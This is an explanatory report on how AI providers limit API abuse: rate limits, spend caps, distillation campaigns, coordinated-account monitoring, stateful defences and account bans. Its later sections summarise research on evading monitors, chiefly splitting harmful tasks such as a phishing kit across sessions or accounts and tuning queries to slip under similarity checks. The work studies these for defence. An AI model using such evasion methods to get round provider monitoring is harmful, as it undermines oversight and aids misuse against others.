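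Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but for different reasons. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Withholding a model from general release protects it from mass abuse without relying on filters, because most attackers can't open an account. This doesn't protect models already on sale.

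## What can rate limits stop?

The simplest control on volume for models already on sale is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens one customer may use in a given time. It applies regardless of what the requests contain, so it also limits harmless-looking ones that filters let through. But the cap applies to each customer separately, so an abuser with thousands of accounts is treated as thousands of customers.

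### How a rate limit works

Anthropic uses the token bucket method, according to *Rate limits*, its guide for API customers. A token in this method is a permit to use the service, and is called a permit here to avoid confusion with the tokens of text that models read.

A rate limit can work like a bucket that holds 60 permits and gains one every second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error instead of an answer. If a customer with a full bucket sends 100 requests at once, the first 60 go through and the other 40 fail. After that, he can send one request a second or wait a minute for the bucket to refill.

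If the bucket holds *B* permits and gains *r* per second, the most a customer can send in *t* seconds is

B + rt

In this example that is 86,460 requests in a day, all but 60 of them from the refill. The refill rate therefore limits sustained use, and the capacity limits bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which amounts to a very small bucket. Nearly all of the 100 simultaneous requests would then fail.

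A simpler counter that resets every minute would let a customer send 120 requests in two seconds, 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. The bucket would let through only about 62 in that time.

Providers usually apply several limits together, and the tightest one caps the request rate. On Anthropic's entry-level tier, a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 can send up to 4,000 requests a minute and use up to 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The one-cent request from the cost formula had 500 input tokens and 150 output tokens. The input limit would allow 1,000 of these requests a minute, but the output limit allows only about 667.

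Anthropic doesn't count input that it has recently processed and stored toward its rate limits, so a customer who sends the same long instructions with every request can use far more input than the stated limit. This helps honest developers, but it would help the dating-app studio just as much.

### Whose requests count together

A rate limit on each API key is easy to evade if a customer can create more keys. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, its term for a customer's account and all the keys in it. Customers can divide their organisation into workspaces and give each one a lower limit.

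OpenAI also sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. An app with 10,000 users therefore counts as a single customer. OpenAI advises developers to cap what each of their users can do in a day, week or month, and to block or review anyone who exceeds the cap.

A provider can also count requests by internet address, which catches someone who opens many accounts from one machine. But everyone in an office may share an address, and attackers can route their traffic through other people's home connections.

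Both companies raise a customer's limits as it builds up a history of use or spending. Anthropic's standard tiers also have monthly spend caps:

| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Fable 5.2 requests per minute | Fable 5.2 output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 800,000 |

New organisations may begin below the Start tier, with lower limits that Anthropic describes as part of its fraud prevention.

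For sustained abuse, the spend cap is much stricter than the per-minute limits. At one cent a request, a $500 cap allows 50,000 requests. An account sending 667 a minute would reach the cap in 75 minutes, and Anthropic would then refuse further requests until the next month unless it agreed to raise the cap.

### What limits do well

A cap like this can seriously slow a broad search for weaknesses. Running the 2024 Best-of-N attack to its limit on every test request would take 1.59 million tries, or about 32 months of one Start account's budget. Finding each serious vulnerability in Anthropic's older classifiers took roughly 53,000 queries, slightly more than one account's monthly budget.

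Rate limits are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants a single answer. At 667 requests a minute, 10,000 tries take 15 minutes. The AI lab that tested more than twelve thousand ways to extract Claude's reasoning could have run those tests from one account in under 20 minutes, for about $120.

Providers also limit how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. OpenAI recommends that customers who reach a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. If a thief takes over a large customer's account, this delay gives the provider more time to notice before the traffic peaks.

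Spend caps also limit the damage from a leaked key. Anthropic's September misuse report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. A thief could spend at most $500 a month on a Start account, but up to $200,000 a month on a Scale account. Customers can set lower caps, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes hard limits for an organisation or a single project. A project limit is safer, because a thief who exhausts the whole organisation's budget also shuts down the owner's service.

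### The distillation campaigns

Illicit distillation is a hard test of rate limits, because it needs an enormous number of requests and most of them look like ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says Chinese labs got access mainly through resellers with large pools of fraudulent accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. According to the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them, mostly about coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, collected more than 3.4 million.

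DeepSeek collected only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, but used some of them for specialised work, such as having Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A lab can use such grades to train another model.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. If the two counts cover the same activity, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, so the campaign grew much larger after Anthropic found it.

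At its peak, the Alibaba operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It targeted Claude's written reasoning on long software tasks, which Anthropic says Alibaba used to train three generations of its Qwen models.

The September report named six other labs. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

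Zhipu sent 3.4 million requests over 17 days, many of them to clean up reasoning it had already taken from Claude. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude in about 400,000 requests. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds the published volumes up to roughly 190 million exchanges.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' conversations. No rate limit on SenseTime's own accounts could have stopped this. MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

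### Disputes over the accusations

Anthropic made these attributions itself, using evidence such as internet addresses and request metadata, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. CyberScoop reported that three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, made a similar accusation in a joint advisory in September. The advisory lends the attributions some support, but it may rest partly on the same evidence, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

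Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report and that DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said that American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry had earlier said that accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model lacked any actual evidence. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated that earlier statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, points out that the ministry was denying the distillation while arguing that both countries do it.

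China's internet regulator seems to have taken part of Anthropic's report seriously. Stan, citing The Information, writes that the regulator summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data that may have reached Anthropic. The regulator had not decided on any penalty.

Some outside researchers doubted the earlier claims about Kimi K3 before Anthropic published its detailed figures. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, July 2026) reported that they saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. A Chinese expert who rejected the Alibaba claims in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) is less independent, because he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused.

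Nobody has established how much the labs gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, writes that distillation lowers some costs without removing the shortage of computing power. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests it could make American limits on chip sales less effective.

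ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in areas such as coding from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. If so, a rate limit that halved a campaign's volume might leave the lab with most of the benefit.

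### How little each account sent

The case against per-account limits depends only on the numbers of exchanges and accounts, not on which company was behind the traffic. Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts much more reliably than it can identify a customer's employer.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
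| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |

Even on the peak day, an Alibaba account sent about one exchange every 100 seconds. Anthropic's current Start tier allows 1,000 requests a minute for the Opus models that Alibaba targeted, enough to fit an account's whole day of traffic into one minute. Moonshot's accounts each sent about one request every four hours, fewer than many office workers send to a chatbot.

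The February report doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account in total. Usage per account varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so even if it had 900, they would have averaged nearly 3,800 exchanges each.

Spend caps may have been a bigger obstacle. At one cent each, 860 exchanges a day would cost about $260 a month, well under the current Start cap of $500. Exchanges with long reasoning cost more, and at ten cents each, an account would reach the cap in six days.

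If Anthropic had cut every account's limit to 100 exchanges a day, the Alibaba operation would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up its peak volume of 3 million exchanges a day. At the illustrative price of $5 each, the additional accounts would have cost about $130,000. That is less than five days' usage at peak volume, which would cost $30,000 a day at one cent per exchange. Resellers can supply accounts on this scale, since one network in the February report ran more than 20,000 at once.

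Moonshot's forwarding wouldn't have been affected. Even a limit of five requests a day would only have made Moonshot find about 620 more accounts, and almost no honest customer could work with such a limit.

### Limiting something scarce

The total number of requests an operator can send is the limit per account multiplied by the number of accounts. If accounts are cheap, a stricter limit mostly makes the operator buy more of them. To restrict the total, the provider has to tie the limit to something the operator can't easily get more of.

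A provider could set a rate limit for each payment method. In February, Anthropic found that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods, so this limit would have counted those accounts together. But Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used virtual cards, whose numbers are easy to generate, and other resellers used stolen cards. The limit works only if the provider is selective about which cards it accepts.

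Verified identities are harder to get in bulk. If each account had required a different real person, Moonshot's reseller would have had to find 5,380 people willing to lend their names, or forge documents well enough to pass the checks. Anthropic can now require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but an account that sends six requests a day may never look suspicious.

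Anthropic already has limits per organisation, but an organisation in its system is only a customer record, and the dating-app operation had many throwaway ones. The real companies or resellers behind the records are scarcer, so a limit should cover all the accounts belonging to one of them. Moonshot's accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, so a shared limit of 1,000 a day would have blocked about 97% of those requests.

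To apply a shared limit, the provider must first work out which accounts belong together, for instance from common timing and infrastructure. Resellers make this harder by sending different customers' requests through the same accounts. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A limit on all of a reseller's accounts would also affect unrelated people who had bought access through them.

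### What strict limits cost heavy users

Per-account limits most restrict honest customers, because they have no reason to split their traffic across accounts. A company with 5,000 employees who each send six requests a day produces about the same volume as Moonshot's forwarding, but from one account. A cap of 100 requests a day per account would block the company within minutes but would not affect the 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

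Even generous limits cause trouble when demand is uneven. An app that becomes popular overnight may hit OpenAI's restriction on sudden growth while still within its ordinary limits. Failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps retrying can prolong its own outage. A small business that reaches Anthropic's monthly spend cap on the 20th could lose service for the rest of the month.

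Providers reduce this burden by making exceptions. Customers can ask Anthropic for a higher tier, and those who need more than the Scale tier offers must contact its sales staff. That takes time, but it lets Anthropic check that a real business is behind the account before allowing more traffic.

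## How does monitoring find coordinated abuse?

A provider can limit everything one operator sends only if it knows which accounts belong to that operator, which it can rarely tell from a single request. Anthropic's February report on distillation gives an example modelled on prompts the company had seen in bulk. The user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. An honest analyst could have written this prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

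Coordinated-account detection compares requests and accounts with one another, so it can pick out the lab's accounts without blocking the honest analysts. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have to block both groups or let both through. To make these comparisons, the provider has to store some history and wait until there are enough requests to form a pattern.

### What links accounts to one operator

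Each of the usual signals also has innocent explanations:

| Signal | What suggests one operator | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts use the same card | A company paying for its staff |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop or change task together | Colleagues with the same working hours |
| Internet address | Accounts connect through the same proxy | People in one office or university |
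| Prompt structure | Accounts send one template with small changes | Students doing the same assignment |
| Topic | Nearly all traffic is about a few skills | A specialist firm |

Signals are much stronger in combination. Suppose 5% of honest accounts use a template resembling the analyst prompt. One account using it is very weak evidence of abuse. But if ten accounts share a payment card and six of them use the template, chance is a poor explanation, because six or more of ten unrelated honest accounts would use it only about three times in a million. This calculation assumes that the accounts choose their prompts independently, which would not be true of ten students on the same course.

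Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought the operator was balancing the load between accounts, partly to avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic traced it through request metadata (information sent along with a request) that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For the MiniMax campaign, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. A provider can ban accounts without knowing who runs them, but knowing helps it warn other companies.

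### From screening to enforcement

Like Constitutional Classifiers++, a monitoring system usually starts by running a check that takes little compute on all traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects cyber misuse. In a test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set the detection threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%. A 5% false-positive rate is too high for banning users, but a provider could send the flagged sessions to a slower, more careful check.

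A search for harmful content will miss most spam and distillation, so the provider also needs to find patterns in requests that look harmless. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the summaries. A model then gives each group a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy for staff to explore.

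Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were all generating search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexual roleplay, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operators used formats that a text-matching search would have missed, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

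Similar conversations don't prove that one person is behind them, so the next step is to investigate the accounts. Anthropic has since built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers. Sharing matters because resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms. AWS doesn't share stored Bedrock conversations with Anthropic, so if an operator splits its accounts between the two, neither company can see the whole pattern in its own records.

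People make the final decisions. When Clio found a suspicious group, a few designated Anthropic employees reviewed the flagged conversations under strict access controls. In 2024, Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict anyone based on Clio's groups alone. Coordination could justify a ban for a minor violation. Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for one piece of explicit content, but it removed the roleplay accounts because they were acting together.

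The accounts may keep working until their review is complete. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account sent about 860 requests a day, so a two-day delay would have given the operator about 1,700 more answers per account.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than abusive ones if abuse is rare. Suppose 1% of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive. If its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts (9,500 of 10,000) and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones (9,900 of 990,000), more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent.

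In general, if a fraction *b* of accounts is abusive, and the detector flags a fraction *t* of abusive accounts and *f* of innocent ones, the share of flagged accounts that are really abusive is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

In the example, 49% of flagged accounts are abusive. If only one account in 1,000 were abusive, that share would fall to about 9%. Catching more abusers hardly raises the share, because a detector that caught all 10,000 in the original example would still flag the same 9,900 innocent users. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to 990.

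A second check of the 19,400 flagged accounts can remove most of the innocent users. If it confirms 90% of the abusers and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent users, 8,550 abusers and 99 innocent users remain. Human reviewers could do this check, but at ten minutes per account, it would take one person more than 80 working weeks.

The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A second classifier that reads the same text might well make the same mistakes. Payment records would be a better second check, since people who ask about Dungeons & Dragons are no more likely than other users to share a payment card with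 200 accounts.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers tried to detect attacks by examining series of queries to image classifiers, which are models that label pictures, before they tried this with language models. An attacker can make small changes to a picture until the classifier labels it wrongly. An attacker who can't see inside the model has to send many almost identical pictures and watch how the label changes.

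*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attackers by the series of similar pictures they submit. The system compared each new picture with the most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the average distance was too small, the provider would close the account. The threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The paper measured the attacker's cost by the number of accounts he would lose before succeeding, which is similar to the account cost in the formula for attacks on language models.

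An attacker with enough accounts could accept those losses. *Blacklight* (2020) made this criticism and proposed a defence that compared each query with earlier ones from all accounts and rejected any that were too similar, so opening a new account no longer helped. In tests, none of the standard attacks succeeded.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers could learn from the rejections. Their attacks first worked out how similar two queries could be before the defence reacted, then kept new queries just different enough to avoid triggering it. Against four defences, including these two, the success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Making the similarity test stricter is an imperfect fix because it will also flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against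 Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) studies this trade-off formally.

Language model providers can at least make their reactions less informative to attackers. Chen and colleagues suggested banning an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query exposed them. A provider that investigates a whole network and then bans all its accounts together has the same advantage, though the accounts keep getting answers in the meantime.

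### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

Attackers can also avoid detection by splitting a forbidden task into permitted ones. To build a phishing kit, for example, someone can ask in separate sessions for a website migration, a password-reset email and a clean-up of demonstration content. Each request could come from an ordinary web developer, but together the results make a fake login page and an email that sends victims to it.

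*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two such tasks, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail. Attackers succeeded 18.7% of the time when they put all the steps in one prompt, 26% when they spread them over one conversation, and 37.4% when they gave each step to a fresh session. Splitting the task made little difference against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Filters can do little against a harmful task split into parts if they see only one part at a time. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as invoice tampering and data theft, and split each into about six parts. Three safety classifiers each rated about 97% of the parts harmless. AI agents also refused the parts much less often than the whole tasks.

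A monitor detects misuse better when it remembers what each user has asked. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured this using AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. One model scored 0.71 when it judged prompts separately and 0.86 when it saw up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together. Keeping the most suspicious prompts, rather than the most recent, stops an attacker from pushing the evidence out of memory with harmless questions, though large numbers of them still caused many more false alarms.

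Isak and Dressman propose keeping a checklist instead. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email, and the monitor ticks off each component a user obtains. Ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions can't dilute them. The monitor flags a user who has obtained enough components from any one list. However, attacks the experts didn't think of have no list, and an honest web developer could obtain several phishing components in a normal month.

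Detecting the attack in time is also difficult. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling whether a conversation contained a split-up attack, with an AUC of 0.95. But every set-up was poor at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. If the alarm comes after the agent has emailed stolen passwords, the provider can ban the account but can't recall the email.

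All these monitors follow a single conversation or user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks spread over many accounts. In the paper's attack, a weaker model without strong safeguards planned a hacking task and gave small pieces of it to a stronger model, disguised as ordinary engineering work. The weaker model solved none of the difficult test tasks alone, but up to 40% with the stronger model's help. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

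One defence uses little compute to score how suspicious each request is, and groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model evaluates the evidence together and either blocks or allows the current request. The defence adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The improvement was modest. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the system caught over 80%, at a somewhat higher false-alarm rate. The base-rate problem applies here too. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 false alarms. On a real service, abuse may be much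 rarer than one conversation in 100.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its workings. They could sometimes split an attack between groups by renaming files or changing vocabulary, so Brown and colleagues compared each request with several related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt from different accounts. Monitoring built for coordinated abuse can therefore expose people searching for a new exploit.

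### When nothing links the accounts

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a hacking tool. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers on his own computer. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, the provider cannot tell from its records which case it is seeing.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, split 91 harmful programming tasks into parts and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They then tested ten policies, including one with no defence and one that knew exactly which part each request would supply. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of the matching harmless requests. On types of task that the defences hadn't seen, policies within that 1% limit let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and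 all of them by the second.

Defence is easier when the provider can recognise its customers. If honest users keep returning through the same accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, the provider can refuse certain requests from new accounts. In an idealised version of this case, Sun and colleagues found that a defender could stop every single-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of the matching honest requests. This rose to 17.5% if honest users also arrived through new accounts. Retries weaken the defence even when honest users keep the same accounts. With honest refusals held at 1%, 37% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had two attempts at each part, and 92% succeeded with 16 attempts.

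These results look much worse than those of Brown and colleagues, partly because Sun and colleagues' honest users asked for exactly the same parts as the attackers, which made them harder to tell apart. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks. Real traffic probably contains both kinds of honest request. A monitor should do better against attacks that need unusual parts than against those made from code that thousands of people request every day.

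Real operators also leave more traces than the attackers in this model. To keep accounts from being linked, an operator has to give each one its own payment method and internet connection, and vary its prompts and hours of use. Monitoring can therefore make accounts more expensive to run even when it fails to detect them.

Resellers spread that expense over many customers and also obscure who sent each request. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, explains that the provider sees the proxy's internet address instead of the user's. Resellers also mix their customers' requests, so the provider may recognize that accounts belong to a reseller but not know which requests come from the same person. Qian argues that this makes a harmful task split over several proxy accounts much harder to detect than coordinated spam. A stolen API key also helps hide the attacker, because the payment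 details and most of the history belong to the victim.

Clio also can't find a rare but serious event, such as one person getting help with a weapon, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The provider has to rely on classifiers that check individual exchanges to catch such events.

### Privacy and stored conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' plans. A system that stores these conversations and compares them across accounts could expose secrets or help a government find its critics, and many users would object even if nobody misused it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find Clio invasive. They also warn that grouped data can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member.

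Anthropic replies that analysts can learn from the groups without reading conversations. It instructs Clio's models to leave private details out of the summaries. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group description that still contains private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Outsiders have begun to test such protections. For example, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

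Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check mainly apply to research on how people use Claude. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns both off, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. There is a good reason for this, since a rule that discards small groups would also discard a small ring of abusers. But users' privacy then depends on Anthropic controlling its staff's access, which outsiders can't easily verify.

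Some business customers avoid the problem by having the provider keep none of their data. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio. This protects their secrets, but Clio would also miss a thief using one of their API keys.

For everyone else, deleting records sooner limits what a leak or a curious employee could expose, but it also makes slow campaigns harder to detect. AWS can keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. In that time, an account that sent requests as rarely as Moonshot's forwarding accounts did would send fewer than 180.

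## Do account bans work?

Providers usually close accounts that monitoring identifies as abusive. A ban takes effect immediately, but the person behind the account can continue unless another account is hard to get. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, yet resellers were still offering Claude at a fraction of the official price in July.

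### What the ban totals count

Anthropic publishes its figures every six months on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. The latest, from Anthropic (2026), are in the last row:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
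| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's stated grounds for banning accounts widened over these two years. For the first of these totals and for the following six months, Anthropic (2025) cited only breaches of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. The later totals can therefore include people who did nothing harmful with Claude but used it from an unsupported region.

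The wider grounds for bans can't explain the whole jump in 2026, because they already applied in the previous six months. Anthropic may have enforced them more strictly, found more abuse or faced more of it. It doesn't break the total down by reason, but it does say it sent 15,079 child safety reports to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Even if each report concerned a different account, those accounts would make up only about 0.1% of the bans.

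Some banned users are long-standing customers. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes a wave of bans in Russia that began on 1 October. One user said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans in China, describes a user who took care to hide his location for over a year. Anthropic then banned him because its system classified him as under 18.

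A ban total also measures enforcement activity rather than harm prevented. Suppose a spammer sends 500,000 requests a month. If the provider bans each of his accounts after 500 requests, it bans 1,000 accounts a month. If it gets faster and bans each one after 20 requests, it bans 25,000, but he still sends as much spam as before, at a higher cost. If that cost then makes him give up, the number of bans falls to zero, which could look like weaker enforcement.

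Anthropic's ban totals don't include how many requests an account makes before its ban or how soon the operator returns, which would be better measures. Other large AI providers don't appear to publish ban totals (OpenAI's threat reports describe particular operations it has disrupted), so there is no way to check whether Anthropic's increase is typical of the industry.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much rule-breakers use Anthropic's services. Customers it had identified as breaking its policies or terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Total revenue was $33.2 billion, so these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of them must have kept their accounts long enough to spend a lot of money. Anthropic told investors that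 stricter enforcement might slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to be lenient with customers who break the rules.

### How many bans are mistakes?

Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in each of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic banned far more accounts in the later period and so caught more innocent people. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or had better evidence after the company introduced identity checks in April.

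The 42,000 successful appeals are a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because some innocent users won't have appealed. If all banned users were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Some banned users appeal. 袁 describes an appeal template that a user of the Chinese forum LINUX DO posted in August 2024, with advice on the subject line, the grounds to give and how to explain unusual logins. Accepting every appeal would return resellers' accounts, while a strict process leaves more honest customers locked out.

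### Where replacement accounts come from

The Chinese resellers known as transfer stations rarely create their own accounts. Qian describes a chain of specialists, most of whom never deal with one another directly. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, other businesses supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and engineers study Anthropic's software to see what it checks. The reseller buys from these suppliers and forwards its customers' requests. Banning a reseller's accounts leaves its suppliers in business.

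Much of the discount comes from credit and subscriptions that AI companies offer to attract customers. Merchants collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, misuse discounts for companies and universities, and resell other people's unused allowances. Some split one $200-a-month subscription among several users, which is profitable because the subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy at per-token prices. Others open accounts with stolen cards, which costs them almost nothing. Qian found it difficult to verify what share of the supply comes from these accounts.

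Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found more than half a dozen such services through underground forums and messaging apps. One, called Poison Claude, charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token and advertised that it pooled accounts with $100 in free AWS credit. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. Another, Ecomagent, said it used credits meant for startups. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in such credits, and Anthropic up to $100,000.

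Okta puts typical discounts at 70% to 90% off the list price, the same range Qian gives. Okta draws on Qian's work, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

Prices this low are some evidence of how long accounts survive. Suppose a reseller pays $5 for an account with $100 of credit and charges customers 10% of the list price. A request listed at one cent earns the reseller a tenth of a cent, so the account must last 5,000 requests to pay for itself. If the provider banned it after 500, the reseller would lose $4.50. A reseller that stays in business at this price must have accounts that last for thousands of requests, pay much less than $5 for them, or make money in some other way.

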